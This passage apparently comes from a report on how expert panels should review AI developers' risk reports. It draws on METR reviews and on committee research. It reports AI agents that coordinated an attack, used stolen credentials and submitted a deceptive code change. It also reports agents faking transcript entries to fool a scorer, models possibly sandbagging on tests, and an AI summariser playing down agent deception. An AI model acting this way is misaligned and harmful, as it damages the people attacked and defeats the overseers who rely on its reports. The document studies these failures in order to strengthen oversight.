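The report relied on a survey of Anthropic's own staff. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. METR accepted it because its own tests suggested the model couldn't do AI research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its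 release.

METR again published an original and an updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and recommended that readers use the original. The updated version still concludes that Anthropic's report does not adequately support its conclusion.

The March review also relied partly on events after release. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A panel that reviews a model before release doesn't have this evidence, so it may have to say that it can't reach a conclusion in cases where METR could.

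The example panel accepts the developer's conclusion for a reason that the developer never gave. All nine members think that better tools and repeated attempts would probably take the model past 20 tasks, so the developer's third claim fails, and so does the argument that depends on it. Eight members still think the model is probably below the threshold, largely because they expect people watching a real network to stop it in time. The report has to state prominently that the panel's reason differs from the developer's. Otherwise the developer can truthfully announce that the panel accepted its conclusion, and readers will assume that the developer's tests were sound.

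A headline could also easily misrepresent the agreement in METR's October review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A conclusion that depends on a model's limited abilities may not apply to its successor, so a panel should record which kind of evidence its conclusion depends on.

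### What the panel keeps

The example panel's rapporteur keeps seven kinds of record.

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Evidence versions | The name, date and version of every file the members used, and when it arrived |
| Question log | Each question, who asked it, the answer and its date, or a note that no answer came |
| First and final ratings | Every member's numbers from days 7 and 12, under a code letter |
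| Reasons for changes | The fact or argument that moved each member |
| Recusals | Who stood aside, from which claim, when and why |
| Redactions | What kind of information the developer removed, its reason, and whether the panel agreed |
| Dissents | The full text, the majority's reply and any revisions |

First ratings are easy to lose because later ones overwrite them in the same spreadsheet. Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 cited a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that, with better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that three of them had originally called this likely and two had called it already possible. All five changed their answers after a follow-up, which METR thought might have put them under pressure. METR knew about the changes only because Anthropic had published the original answers elsewhere.

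It also helps to file everything under the claim it concerns. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) numbers its claims about misalignment from 1 to 8 and divides some of them further, so a reviewer can attach an objection to claim 3.2 rather than to the whole report. The example panel has five claims and one extra question, so its record needs six main entries. The entry for claim 3 might look like this.

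| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | 3. With a real attacker's attempts, tools and computing time, the model would still solve fewer than 20 tasks |
| Evidence | Developer's test results, version 2; crash logs, version 1; both institutes' repeat runs, received on day 7 |
| Main question | Q17, day 3, from the test engineer: could the model continue after a tool crashed? Answer, day 4: no, the run ended |
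| First ratings | Median 15% likely to be true, range 5–50% |
| Final ratings | Median 15%, range 5–20% |
| Reasons for changes | Member F, from 50% to 20%: had counted the nine crashed runs as real failures. Member H, from 35% to 15%: accepted the statistician's calculation for five attempts |
| Severity | Significant according to eight members, critical according to one |
| Recusals | None |
| Redactions | Names of two tools, with no effect on any rating |
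| Dissents | None on this claim; one on the overall conclusion |
| Follow-up | Developer to repeat the nine crashed tasks and publish the result |

The median stays at 15%, so without the first ratings and the reasons, readers wouldn't know that two members had changed their minds. The severity line uses METR's definitions. Most members call the problem significant because they would accept the developer's conclusion even without claim 3, but the dissenter would not accept it without that claim.

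The staff keep the list that matches code letters to names separate from the ratings. In a group of nine, a reader of the full record could often guess who "Member F" is, so the code letters protect members against a casual reader or a partial leak, but not against a determined colleague.

### Verbatim, attributed or summary

A panel can record its meetings word for word, write minutes that name the speakers, or summarise the discussion without names. A verbatim record settles later disputes about who said what, and researchers can learn from it. The research on FDA committee voting described earlier depended on transcripts. But at about 150 words a minute, the example panel's five hours of meetings would produce about 45,000 words, which few people would read. An unattributed summary is quick to read and lets members speak freely, but its writer can leave out an awkward objection without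 anyone outside the panel noticing.

Some of the best evidence on how publicity affects deliberation comes from the US Federal Reserve. Its interest-rate committee, the FOMC, taped its meetings to help staff write the minutes, and most members didn't know that the typed transcripts had been kept. In 1993 the transcripts' existence became public, and the Fed agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, 2018) compares the discussions before and after the change, using software that sorts words into topics. It looks in particular at newer members, who had more reason to care about being read because they had more of a reputation to build than long-serving members.

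Publication seemed to make the newer members better prepared. They raised a wider range of topics and cited more data when the committee discussed the economy. Publication also made them conform more and less willing to debate policy openly. The researchers then measured how far each member's topics spread to later discussion. Newer members became more influential by this measure, which suggests that the gain from preparation outweighed the loss from conformity.

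That result is a reasonable argument for publishing eventually, but it comes from one committee with a powerful chair, and members can influence their colleagues without being accurate. The study also concerns the effect of publishing rather than recording, since the meetings were already being taped. A panel may therefore be able to keep a detailed confidential record without making members much less frank, provided they trust it to stay confidential. An AI panel's members may have more to fear from publicity than central bankers do, since some of their employers depend on the developer for access to models.

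Panels that deliberate in writing create a verbatim, attributed record whenever members comment on a shared document. The example panel keeps these threads in full and writes attributed minutes of its three meetings, which every member can correct within a day. The threads and minutes stay confidential. The published report gives the evidence and arguments without names, except for any signed dissents. Members learn these rules before they join, because publishing the threads later would break the promise of confidentiality that let them write bluntly.

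### Legal disclosure

No panel can promise complete confidentiality. A court can order a person or an organisation to hand over documents despite a confidentiality agreement. Freedom-of-information laws may cover the government institute and, in some places, a public university. If a US federal agency sets up a panel to advise it, the Federal Advisory Committee Act may require open meetings and public records. These laws usually exempt trade secrets and classified material, but somebody has to claim the exemption, and an official or a judge may reject the claim.

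Before day 1, the convener should ask a lawyer which laws could require each of the five institutions to release records, because the answer affects where the panel should keep its own. A member who downloads a thread to a university laptop, or discusses a rating by work email, may have created a document that the university must search for and release. Keeping the record in one system that the convener controls makes this less likely, although some laws also cover records that an institution can access but does not hold.

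The agreement with the developer should require anyone who receives a legal demand to tell the convener and the developer promptly, where the law allows it, so that they can object. Before the review, the panel also needs to set a fixed schedule for deleting rough notes, so that deletion is routine. It has to suspend the schedule as soon as a dispute looks likely, because deleting notes after someone threatens to sue may be destroying evidence.

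### Storing the record safely

A finished record is an attractive target for thieves because it describes a model's dangerous abilities and the gaps in its safeguards in one place. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and people from frontier developers, about the risks of third-party access to frontier AI. It produced a matrix for weighing those risks against the type of access. A panel could similarly sort its stored files by how sensitive they are, and protect a transcript of a successful intrusion far more strictly than a list of meeting dates.

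It is safest for the panel not to keep copies of dangerous transcripts. Within 30 days of publication, the example panel returns or deletes the developer's files and keeps only a digital fingerprint of each, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Even a small change to the file would produce a different code. If the developer later produces a transcript in a dispute, anyone with the fingerprint can check whether it is the version the panel read.

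The developer promises to keep the original files for five years, because a fingerprint is useless if the file is lost. A sceptical convener could ask that a third party hold an encrypted copy, with the key kept elsewhere, but that adds cost and gives attackers another target. The convener keeps the question log, ratings, minutes and dissents for the same five years, on a system disconnected from the internet.

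### The developer checks the facts

On day 13, the developer has one working day to check the panel's draft report. METR gave Anthropic longer, and Anthropic sent back a revised risk report. The revision improved the risk report but changed the document METR was reviewing. The example panel instead judges the version it received. If the developer wants to improve its argument, it can publish a new version later, alongside the panel's report.

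The developer returns its comments on a form with separate columns for factual errors, requests for redaction and disagreements with the panel's judgement. The panel must answer the first two. It returns the disagreements without showing them to the drafters, and the developer can publish them in its own reply. Without separate columns, a complaint such as "the panel overstates the importance of the crashes" can end up among the factual corrections.

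Suppose the developer returns 14 comments. Nine concern facts, and the panel accepts seven of them, including a correction to the model version number in the description of claim 2. Three are redaction requests and two are arguments. The record keeps all 14 comments and the panel's answers. The published report gives the counts and describes any correction that changed a finding. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that, in a similar check, Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes, mostly to wording and clarity, and none to their conclusions.

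New evidence is harder to handle at this stage. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR dropped three objections because Anthropic privately supplied more information. Similar information could arrive on day 13, after the members have given their final ratings. If six members agree that it could change their estimates, they can use the panel's one extension. Otherwise the panel notes in its report that the evidence came too late to assess, which gives the developer a reason to answer earlier next time.

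### Saying whether redactions mattered

Readers need to know whether the redacted material would have changed their minds. METR considered the scope of the five redactions in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's substantive disagreements. It had used the same criteria in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

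METR concluded that publishing the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm. Anthropic had marked four passages as intellectual property, but METR found that one of them contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. Correcting even a small mislabelling like this matters because a panel that lets it pass will find it harder to object to a more serious one.

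METR's later statements about redactions vary widely. For its report on four companies, it said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text noted otherwise. Its November study of Anthropic's research speed-up was heavily redacted, and METR found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed.

A statement about redactions can be accurate and still leave something out. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, but it had withheld examples from the public version of its own risk report. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A panel's statement about redactions should therefore cover both its own review and the document it reviewed.

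The example panel's developer asks to remove the names of two tools, a description of a safeguard and the model's exact times on the tasks it solved. The panel agrees to the first two removals. The times matter more because the members spent much of day 10 arguing about whether the model would be faster than the people watching the network. On day 14, both sides agree to replace the exact times with a sentence saying that the model's times overlapped with the response times of real monitoring teams. The published statement reads: "The developer removed tool names, safeguard details and exact task times. Of these, only the task times affected our conclusion, and readers cannot check our summary of them."

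The report should also list what the panel could not examine at all. Apollo Research plans to do this in its two reports on OpenAI, according to thezvi. A list of redactions would not include evidence that the reviewers never saw.

### Whether developers act on the findings

Publication doesn't oblige the developer to act. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) looked for public evidence that companies respond to outside evaluations. Stephen Casper's team collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' published frameworks. Of these, 179 met the team's criteria for significant risk.

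The researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented for 154 of the 179 (86%). A response counted only if the company described a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

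In these figures, a developer that quietly fixed a problem, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded, so companies may have ignored fewer than 86% of serious findings. If companies had privately dealt with half of the 154, the true share of findings with a response would be 57% instead of 14%. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth, but a company that has fixed a problem can usually say so without revealing how. The researchers recommend formal mechanisms for response, repair, verification and follow-up, like those in the food, drug, energy, transport and finance industries.

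Developers sometimes reply in public. On the day METR published its November study, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis and new safety and security measures, according to ETV Bharat. The response was quick and fairly open, but it was voluntary, and the company chose which points to address.

A panel can make a response easier to check by making precise requests. METR recommended that Anthropic expand monitoring of its coding tool, Claude Code, from 10% of use to closer to 100%. Anyone with access can later check the percentage. METR also recommended "broadly investigating" whether improvements in alignment tests came from narrow fixes or from better training overall. That request is sensible, but almost any amount of work could satisfy it.

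The example panel's terms require the developer to publish a reply within 30 days. For each numbered finding, the developer states what it has changed, what it will change and by when, or why it disagrees. Three findings need a reply: nine runs ended in tool crashes, the warning line of 20 tasks does not account for repeated attempts, and the test network had no alarms.

The convener sets aside money in the original budget for the rapporteur and the test engineer to work two more days each after the panel has disbanded. After 90 days, they check the developer's reply against new test records and publish a one-page update. If the developer has repeated the nine crashed tasks and the model solved seven, they report that number in the update and ask the nine former members whether it would have changed their estimates. They also state which version of the model the developer tested, because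 the developer may have released another one since.

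## Where lessons from human committees hold and where they may fail

Most of the evidence behind the example panel's rules comes from students, grant reviewers and drug committees, none of whom were judging AI models. How far these findings apply depends first on the kind of question the panel is asked, and a single panel has to answer several kinds.

### Answers a member can show to the others

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin sorted group tasks by whether a member who has the right answer can demonstrate it to the rest. *Group Cognition* (Levine and Smith, 2013) puts algebra problems at one end of this scale and jury verdicts at the other. Anyone who knows algebra can check a solution, but a jury usually can't prove its verdict correct, so it succeeds by reaching agreement. Most tasks fall in between.

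Laughlin and a colleague listed four conditions for a demonstrable answer. The group must agree on a method, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to reach the answer by that method. At least one member must know the answer and be willing and able to show why it is right. The others must be able to recognise the right answer when they see it.

Discussion works very well under these conditions. In the Wason selection task, people see one side of each of four cards and choose which cards to turn over to test a rule of the form "if p, then q". *Due deference to denialism* reports that about 10% of people choose the right cards when working alone, but about 70% of answers are right when groups exchange reasons.

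Suppose each of nine people has a 10% chance of solving a problem alone. If one correct member is enough to convince the rest, the group succeeds 61% of the time (1 − 0.9⁹). Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". For less obvious answers, such as general knowledge, a group tends to need two correct members and succeeds 23% of the time. If the group follows its majority, at least five members have to be right, which happens less than once in 1,000 attempts. *The more the merrier?* explains that "truth wins" breaks down when members who failed to solve a problem can't recognise the solution either.

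The example panel's questions are spread along the whole scale.

| Question | Can a member show the answer? | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer score a crashed run as a failure? | Yes, from the crash log | One member shows the log and another checks it |
| Was the model under-tested, so that five attempts would take it past 20 tasks? | Yes, after a rerun | Run the test |
| Did the model hold back? | Partly, because a remark in a transcript is evidence but silence proves little | Separate judgements, then a search for a test that could tell the explanations apart |
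| Would it beat the staff of a monitored network in one attempt in ten? | Partly, because response times are facts but their relevance is disputed | Check the times, then publish the spread of estimates |
| How likely is serious harm in the next two years? | No | Separate estimates with reasons, and room for dissent |

A panel should never vote on the first question, because one member who has the log ought to prevail over eight who don't. On the last question, a vote of 8 to 1 is only weak evidence of who is right. Larger factions tend to win on matters of judgement partly because they have more speaking time and can put more social pressure on the others. Dissents are therefore most valuable at this end of the scale.

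A panel can make the answer to a question easier to demonstrate. When the nine members agreed on how to read the threshold, they gave themselves a common method, and the repeat runs supplied missing information. Confidentiality makes answers harder to demonstrate. If only the test engineer may see the crash logs, everyone else has to trust the engineer about a scoring error they could otherwise have checked.

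The type of question may also help explain why AI facilitators improved decisions in one experiment and not in another. Córdova and colleagues told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so once a group had collected the facts, it only had to count those ratings. Alsobay and colleagues gave their groups a less clear-cut mix of facts about a city's weather, tourism and transport. A facilitator that draws out facts is more likely to help with the crash logs than with the chance of future harm.

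### When the developer supplies the evidence

In a hidden-profile experiment, the members together always have all the information they need to find the answer. An AI panel can pool everything its members know and still be wrong, because the developer may not have shared the decisive fact. Sharing evidence and calling on the right member is still good advice, but it isn't enough. Drug and reactor committees are more like AI panels, because they also judge evidence that comes from an applicant. But agency staff examine that evidence first, and the agencies have legal powers to demand more.

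The METR and Redwood Research investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how much the choices of the company supplying the evidence matter. OpenAI set the dates and the seven questions the investigators could cover. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of intrusion. On their third visit, it added an overlapping set of 1,196 from a search designed to find every agent that had used the unauthorised message board where the agents planned the attack.

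METR then checked for gaps by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The example panel could pick 20 runs at random from the developer's computing bills and ask for the matching transcripts. This check would take a staff member about a day, and it would work only if the developer couldn't easily edit the bills.

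### Conclusions that expire and mistakes nobody discovers

A reactor design changes slowly, but a developer may retrain a model or give it new tools within weeks of a review. Charnock and colleagues therefore want embedded assessments to run continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or material changes. They accept periodic reviews only as an interim measure.

This weakens the case for slow methods, such as a Delphi process with several rounds spread over months. It also makes the reactor committee's faster review of a second, similar design a less reliable guide, because an AI developer may have changed the tests as well as the model. Some useful experiments may not fit into a review. According to The Decoder, METR would like to see ablation tests, in which researchers remove parts of the training data to find out what caused a behaviour. Retraining a large model for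 such a test would probably take longer than the example panel's 15 days.

The example panel's report lists the exact model version it covers and the changes that would make its conclusion lapse: further training, better tools, or more computing time per attempt. A standing panel could reopen the case after such a change, but an event group like this one can only warn readers that its conclusion no longer applies.

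The panel may also never find out whether it was right. In an experiment by Laughlin, groups tried to guess the rule behind a sequence of playing cards. After each guess they chose another card, and the experimenter told them whether it fitted the actual rule. Because each new card could disprove any rule except the right one, a member who proposed the right rule was very likely to prevail in the end. An AI panel seldom gets this kind of feedback. If the developer takes precautions, nobody learns whether they were needed. If no attack follows, the reason may be that the model was too weak or that nobody tried.

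A panel would learn slowly even if it knew the outcomes. Suppose it estimates that each of ten models has a 20% chance of having crossed a threshold, when the true chance is 40%. If the cases are independent, there is a 17% chance that no more than two have crossed, which would make the panel look accurate or even too cautious. Without feedback, it is hard to know whether a method that helped people predict starfish densities also helps panels judge AI models.

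Smaller predictions are a partial remedy. On day 12, each member of the example panel also predicts how many of the nine crashed tasks the model will solve when the developer repeats them. The predictions can then be compared with the result in the 90-day update. Nine predictions about one number won't show who is best at judging future harm, but they might show that a member is badly overconfident.

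### A model that reacts to the test

Unlike the retina specialists' photographs, a model can react to being examined, so agreement between testers is weaker evidence here than in medicine. If the model recognises all 40 intrusion tasks as tests and deliberately underperforms, both government institutes could get the same low score and all nine members could agree on the wrong answer. Better discussion wouldn't help, because no member would know that the model had underperformed on purpose.

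Written records are less trustworthy for the same reason. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They wrongly believed that the test's automated scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had got their answers, so they worked out how to run one command while the transcript showed another. METR found such false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. All were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR acknowledged that sufficiently ambitious tampering might leave no trace in a transcript.

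Advice to go back to the full record assumes that the record is accurate. The test engineer on the example panel can check this by comparing a sample of transcripts with network logs from a separate machine that the model can't reach. Someone has to set up that machine before the repeat runs start on day 1, because nobody can recreate the logs afterwards.

### Experts with careers at stake

Expert panelists have more reason to prepare, and more reason to hide things, than students who meet for an hour. Their greater reason to prepare suggests that the student experiments exaggerate the problem of unshared facts. Levine and Smith cite studies in which groups concentrated less on shared facts when members knew each other's expertise or when the discussion went on for some time. The example panel meets both conditions, since it has a list of specialities and four days.

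The second difference makes things worse. Levine and Smith point out that people in groups want to find the truth but also have social motives, such as impressing others or keeping a competitive advantage, and may withhold what they know or even share something false. METR faces a related pressure because it wants to stay on good terms with developers. In its report on the incident, it added that it was aware it might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators again. Both concerns affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although it stood by its substantive claims.

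No experiment with student presidents or imaginary pilots could measure the pressure on a panel member to withhold a fact. A chair's invitation to speak up probably won't overcome that pressure, because the member knows the fact and has chosen not to mention it. Sealed first judgements and unsigned dissents are better suited to the problem. For the same reason, studies of FDA and Federal Reserve committees deserve more weight than laboratory work in judging how publicity or voting order affects what experts say.

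### AI that reads the transcripts

The two institutes' repeat runs and the developer's own tests give the example panel 440 transcripts. At half an hour each, reading them all once would take 220 hours, or about 28 of the panel's 135 person-days. The investigators at OpenAI had roughly 1,300 transcripts, whose text Semafor compared to 10,000 novels. Nine people who each read a novel every working day would need more than four years to read that much.

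AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the investigators' reading and were often unreliable. METR reported that one agent overlooked a large amount of data while making an early chart, and that another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which people found hard to spot-check because short extracts made little sense without the surrounding text.

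Some of the errors played down the agents' behaviour. One agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The AI that summarised this episode did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. When METR asked another AI agent to review the behaviour, it suggested that the summary might have made the episode sound too concerning, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

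GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, so METR was partly relying on a model that had taken part in it to explain what had happened. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. METR thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but the investigators could not have done the work in six days without AI.

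Panels could sensibly use AI to find passages and people to interpret them. On the example panel, an AI could search all 440 transcripts for tool crashes, mentions of testing and runs that stopped early. The transcript analyst would then read each flagged passage in context. The analyst would not see any passage the search missed, so the panel needs separate checks for missed passages.

### AI that drafts summaries and group statements

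AI summaries of the panel's threads may misrepresent some views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested AI summaries using 3,000 written opinions on ten public questions and 4,500 ratings of the summaries. The summaries tended to under-represent minority views, and the order of the opinions also biased them. On the example panel, such a summary could shrink the elicitation specialist's objection to half a sentence. If the rapporteur uses an AI for a first draft, it helps to generate two drafts with the comments in different orders and to look closely at anything that appears in only one.

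An AI can also try to write a statement that everyone in a group will accept. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 participants. People in small groups first wrote their own opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted a set of possible group statements (for example, 32). A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combined these predictions, as in a ranked-choice election, to select the leading drafts. The group ranked those drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to write new drafts.

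Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest, at just over 56% according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups also ended up less divided. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the first statements gave majority and minority views weight in proportion to their size. The statements revised after the round of criticism tended to give minorities more than their proportional weight.

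This differs from the finding that AI summaries neglect minorities because the systems were built for different tasks. An ordinary summariser condenses what people wrote. The Habermas Machine selects the statement it predicts the group will rank highest, and it gives critics a second chance to influence the wording. How an AI treats a minority therefore depends on its design. Designers could change the election rule to give the minority more weight, so a panel using such a system would need to know which rule was in place.

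*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also cites a critic, Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. This objection is stronger for an expert panel than for a citizens' group. Citizens discussing the voting age may reasonably want a compromise, but a panel investigating whether a model can break into a network needs an accurate statement, and the experiment measured endorsement rather than accuracy.

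The example panel could safely use such a system to settle the wording of facts that all nine members already accept, but it shouldn't use one for the conclusion or the dissent. The panel should be similarly cautious about AI facilitators, because groups in Córdova and colleagues' experiment sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a choice when they had a facilitator. The extra agreement came with better decisions in that experiment, but on a question without a demonstrable answer, members couldn't tell whether they were agreeing on the right thing.

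### Groups of language models

Several AIs could perhaps correct each other's misreadings of a transcript, but groups of models often fail to pool what each one knows. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks, in which each member of a group has only some of the facts. Groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while a single model with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time.

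On three of the tasks, the researchers also tested people.

| | Before discussion, with partial facts | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The GPT-4.1 groups failed mainly because they didn't share the facts, rather than because they couldn't reason about them. When the researchers made every agent disclose everything in the first round, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. An AI "secretary" that summarised each round raised it only to 24.1%, because it could summarise only what the others had already mentioned. A panel that relies on good summaries to make up for poor sharing may have the same problem.

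The models also gave in to each other too early. Weaker ones tended to agree on an option before the hidden facts came up, and GPT-4.1 groups did worse after 20 rounds of discussion than after 15. Discussion also helped larger groups less, improving accuracy by about 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven.

Telling one agent to disagree roughly doubled the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups, from 23.3% to 49.2%, but cut the accuracy of groups using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 88.9% to 30.6%. A simple procedure worked better. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the best evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. With this procedure, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80%, and two Gemini models also passed 70%. The example panel does something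 similar on day 8, when each member gives the best reason against their own view.

These models are old by late 2026, and newer agents can pool information. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, and together they achieved things that none could have done alone. But sharing information better had not made them better at refusing a bad plan. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR found that some did so despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task.

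Two other papers point to the same weakness. *Consilience* (2026) warns that discussion among AI agents can amplify errors they share, or settle too soon on a persuasive wrong answer. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) states its main finding in its title. If a convener simulated the nine members before choosing them, to see where they would disagree, the simulation would probably show too little disagreement.

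### Safeguards and what they cost

A panel that uses AI for its own work needs some protection against these errors, and each kind of protection takes time or money.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | Cost to the example panel |
|---|---|---|
| Use models from at least two developers | Mistakes and sympathies peculiar to one family of models | A second security review, and twice the computing |
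| Have people read a random sample | Misreadings that the AI did not flag | About 30 hours for 60 transcripts |
| Never rely only on the model under review | A model covering for itself or its copies | Possibly a weaker substitute |
| Disclose all AI use | Readers who assume that people did the reading | About a page of the report |

Using a second developer's model is difficult because the developer under review won't want its transcripts on a competitor's servers. The example panel therefore uses an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, and runs it on the same secure system as the evidence file. The developer under review also supplies one of its older models. That model may share the new one's tendencies, so the transcript analyst reads every passage where the older model and the open-weight model disagree.

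A sample of 60 transcripts is large enough to catch frequent errors. If the AI had misread 5% of all transcripts, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one misreading. But if just one of the 440 transcripts contains the decisive evidence, the sample has only a 14% chance of including it. The analyst therefore reads the flagged passages as well as the sample. For each sampled transcript, the analyst writes down an interpretation before looking at the AI's.

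A person should also draw the sample. METR based one of its estimates about the message board's data on a random sample that GPT-5.6 Sol had selected. A person can draw one in minutes with a list of transcript numbers and a random number generator, which removes one opportunity for the AI to influence what people see.

Computing can be the largest expense. METR used about $400,000 in credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that rate, 440 transcripts would cost about $135,000, more than the nine members' fees. The example panel's intrusion runs are probably much shorter, but the convener should get an estimate before day 1. OpenAI gave METR the credits for free. A panel that accepts the same help should disclose it and get the full amount at the start, so that the developer can't cut it off halfway.

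The disclosure should state each model and version, the job it did and how much of its work people checked. A line such as "we used AI tools to assist our analysis" is too vague to be useful. METR's report is a good example because it describes the agents' mistakes and explains why those mistakes lowered METR's confidence.

### Whether an AI should have a vote

An AI that has read every transcript could also fill in the day 7 form. It would have read more of the evidence than some of the human members. The convener could test it beforehand on hundreds of past questions with known answers, which would partly make up for the lack of feedback on panels. The staff could also run it again without the crash logs to see how much the logs affected its estimate, which isn't possible with a person who has already read them.

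The case against giving an AI a vote is stronger. An AI can't declare its interests or answer for a mistake, and it raises the same conflict of interest as an AI facilitator. It may be too sympathetic to other models, as the analysis at OpenAI suggested. It would also be an obvious target for deception, because it would read transcripts, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to deceive a scorer that they thought would read theirs.

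The panel's median would limit the damage from one bad AI vote. If an AI joined the nine members and wrote 1%, the median would fall from 20% to 17.5%, and if it wrote 99%, the median would stay at 20%. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show that members who vote strategically can manipulate many ways of combining judgements, and conclude that the median is imperfect but performs reasonably well. They add that their analysis is relevant to non-human groups.

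Several AI votes could move the median further than one would. Three copies of a model that all wrote 1% would pull the median down to 12.5%, and three that wrote 99% would push it up to 25%. But if their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the three copies would provide barely more information than one independent judge. A convener who gave votes to AI would have to decide how many, and nobody has a good rule for that.

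The example panel therefore gives its AI reader no vote but still asks for its estimate. The staff keep the number sealed until the members have recorded their final judgements on day 12, so that nobody can defer to it. They then print it in the report, separately from the nine members' numbers. The AI's reasons are useful sooner, so the members get those on day 8. One of the reasons it gives is that the model being evaluated gave up early in four of the failed runs, which might mean that model was holding back. The transcript analyst reads all four and finds that three ended because a tool crashed, which the AI reader had overlooked. The fourth goes into the evidence file under claim 4.
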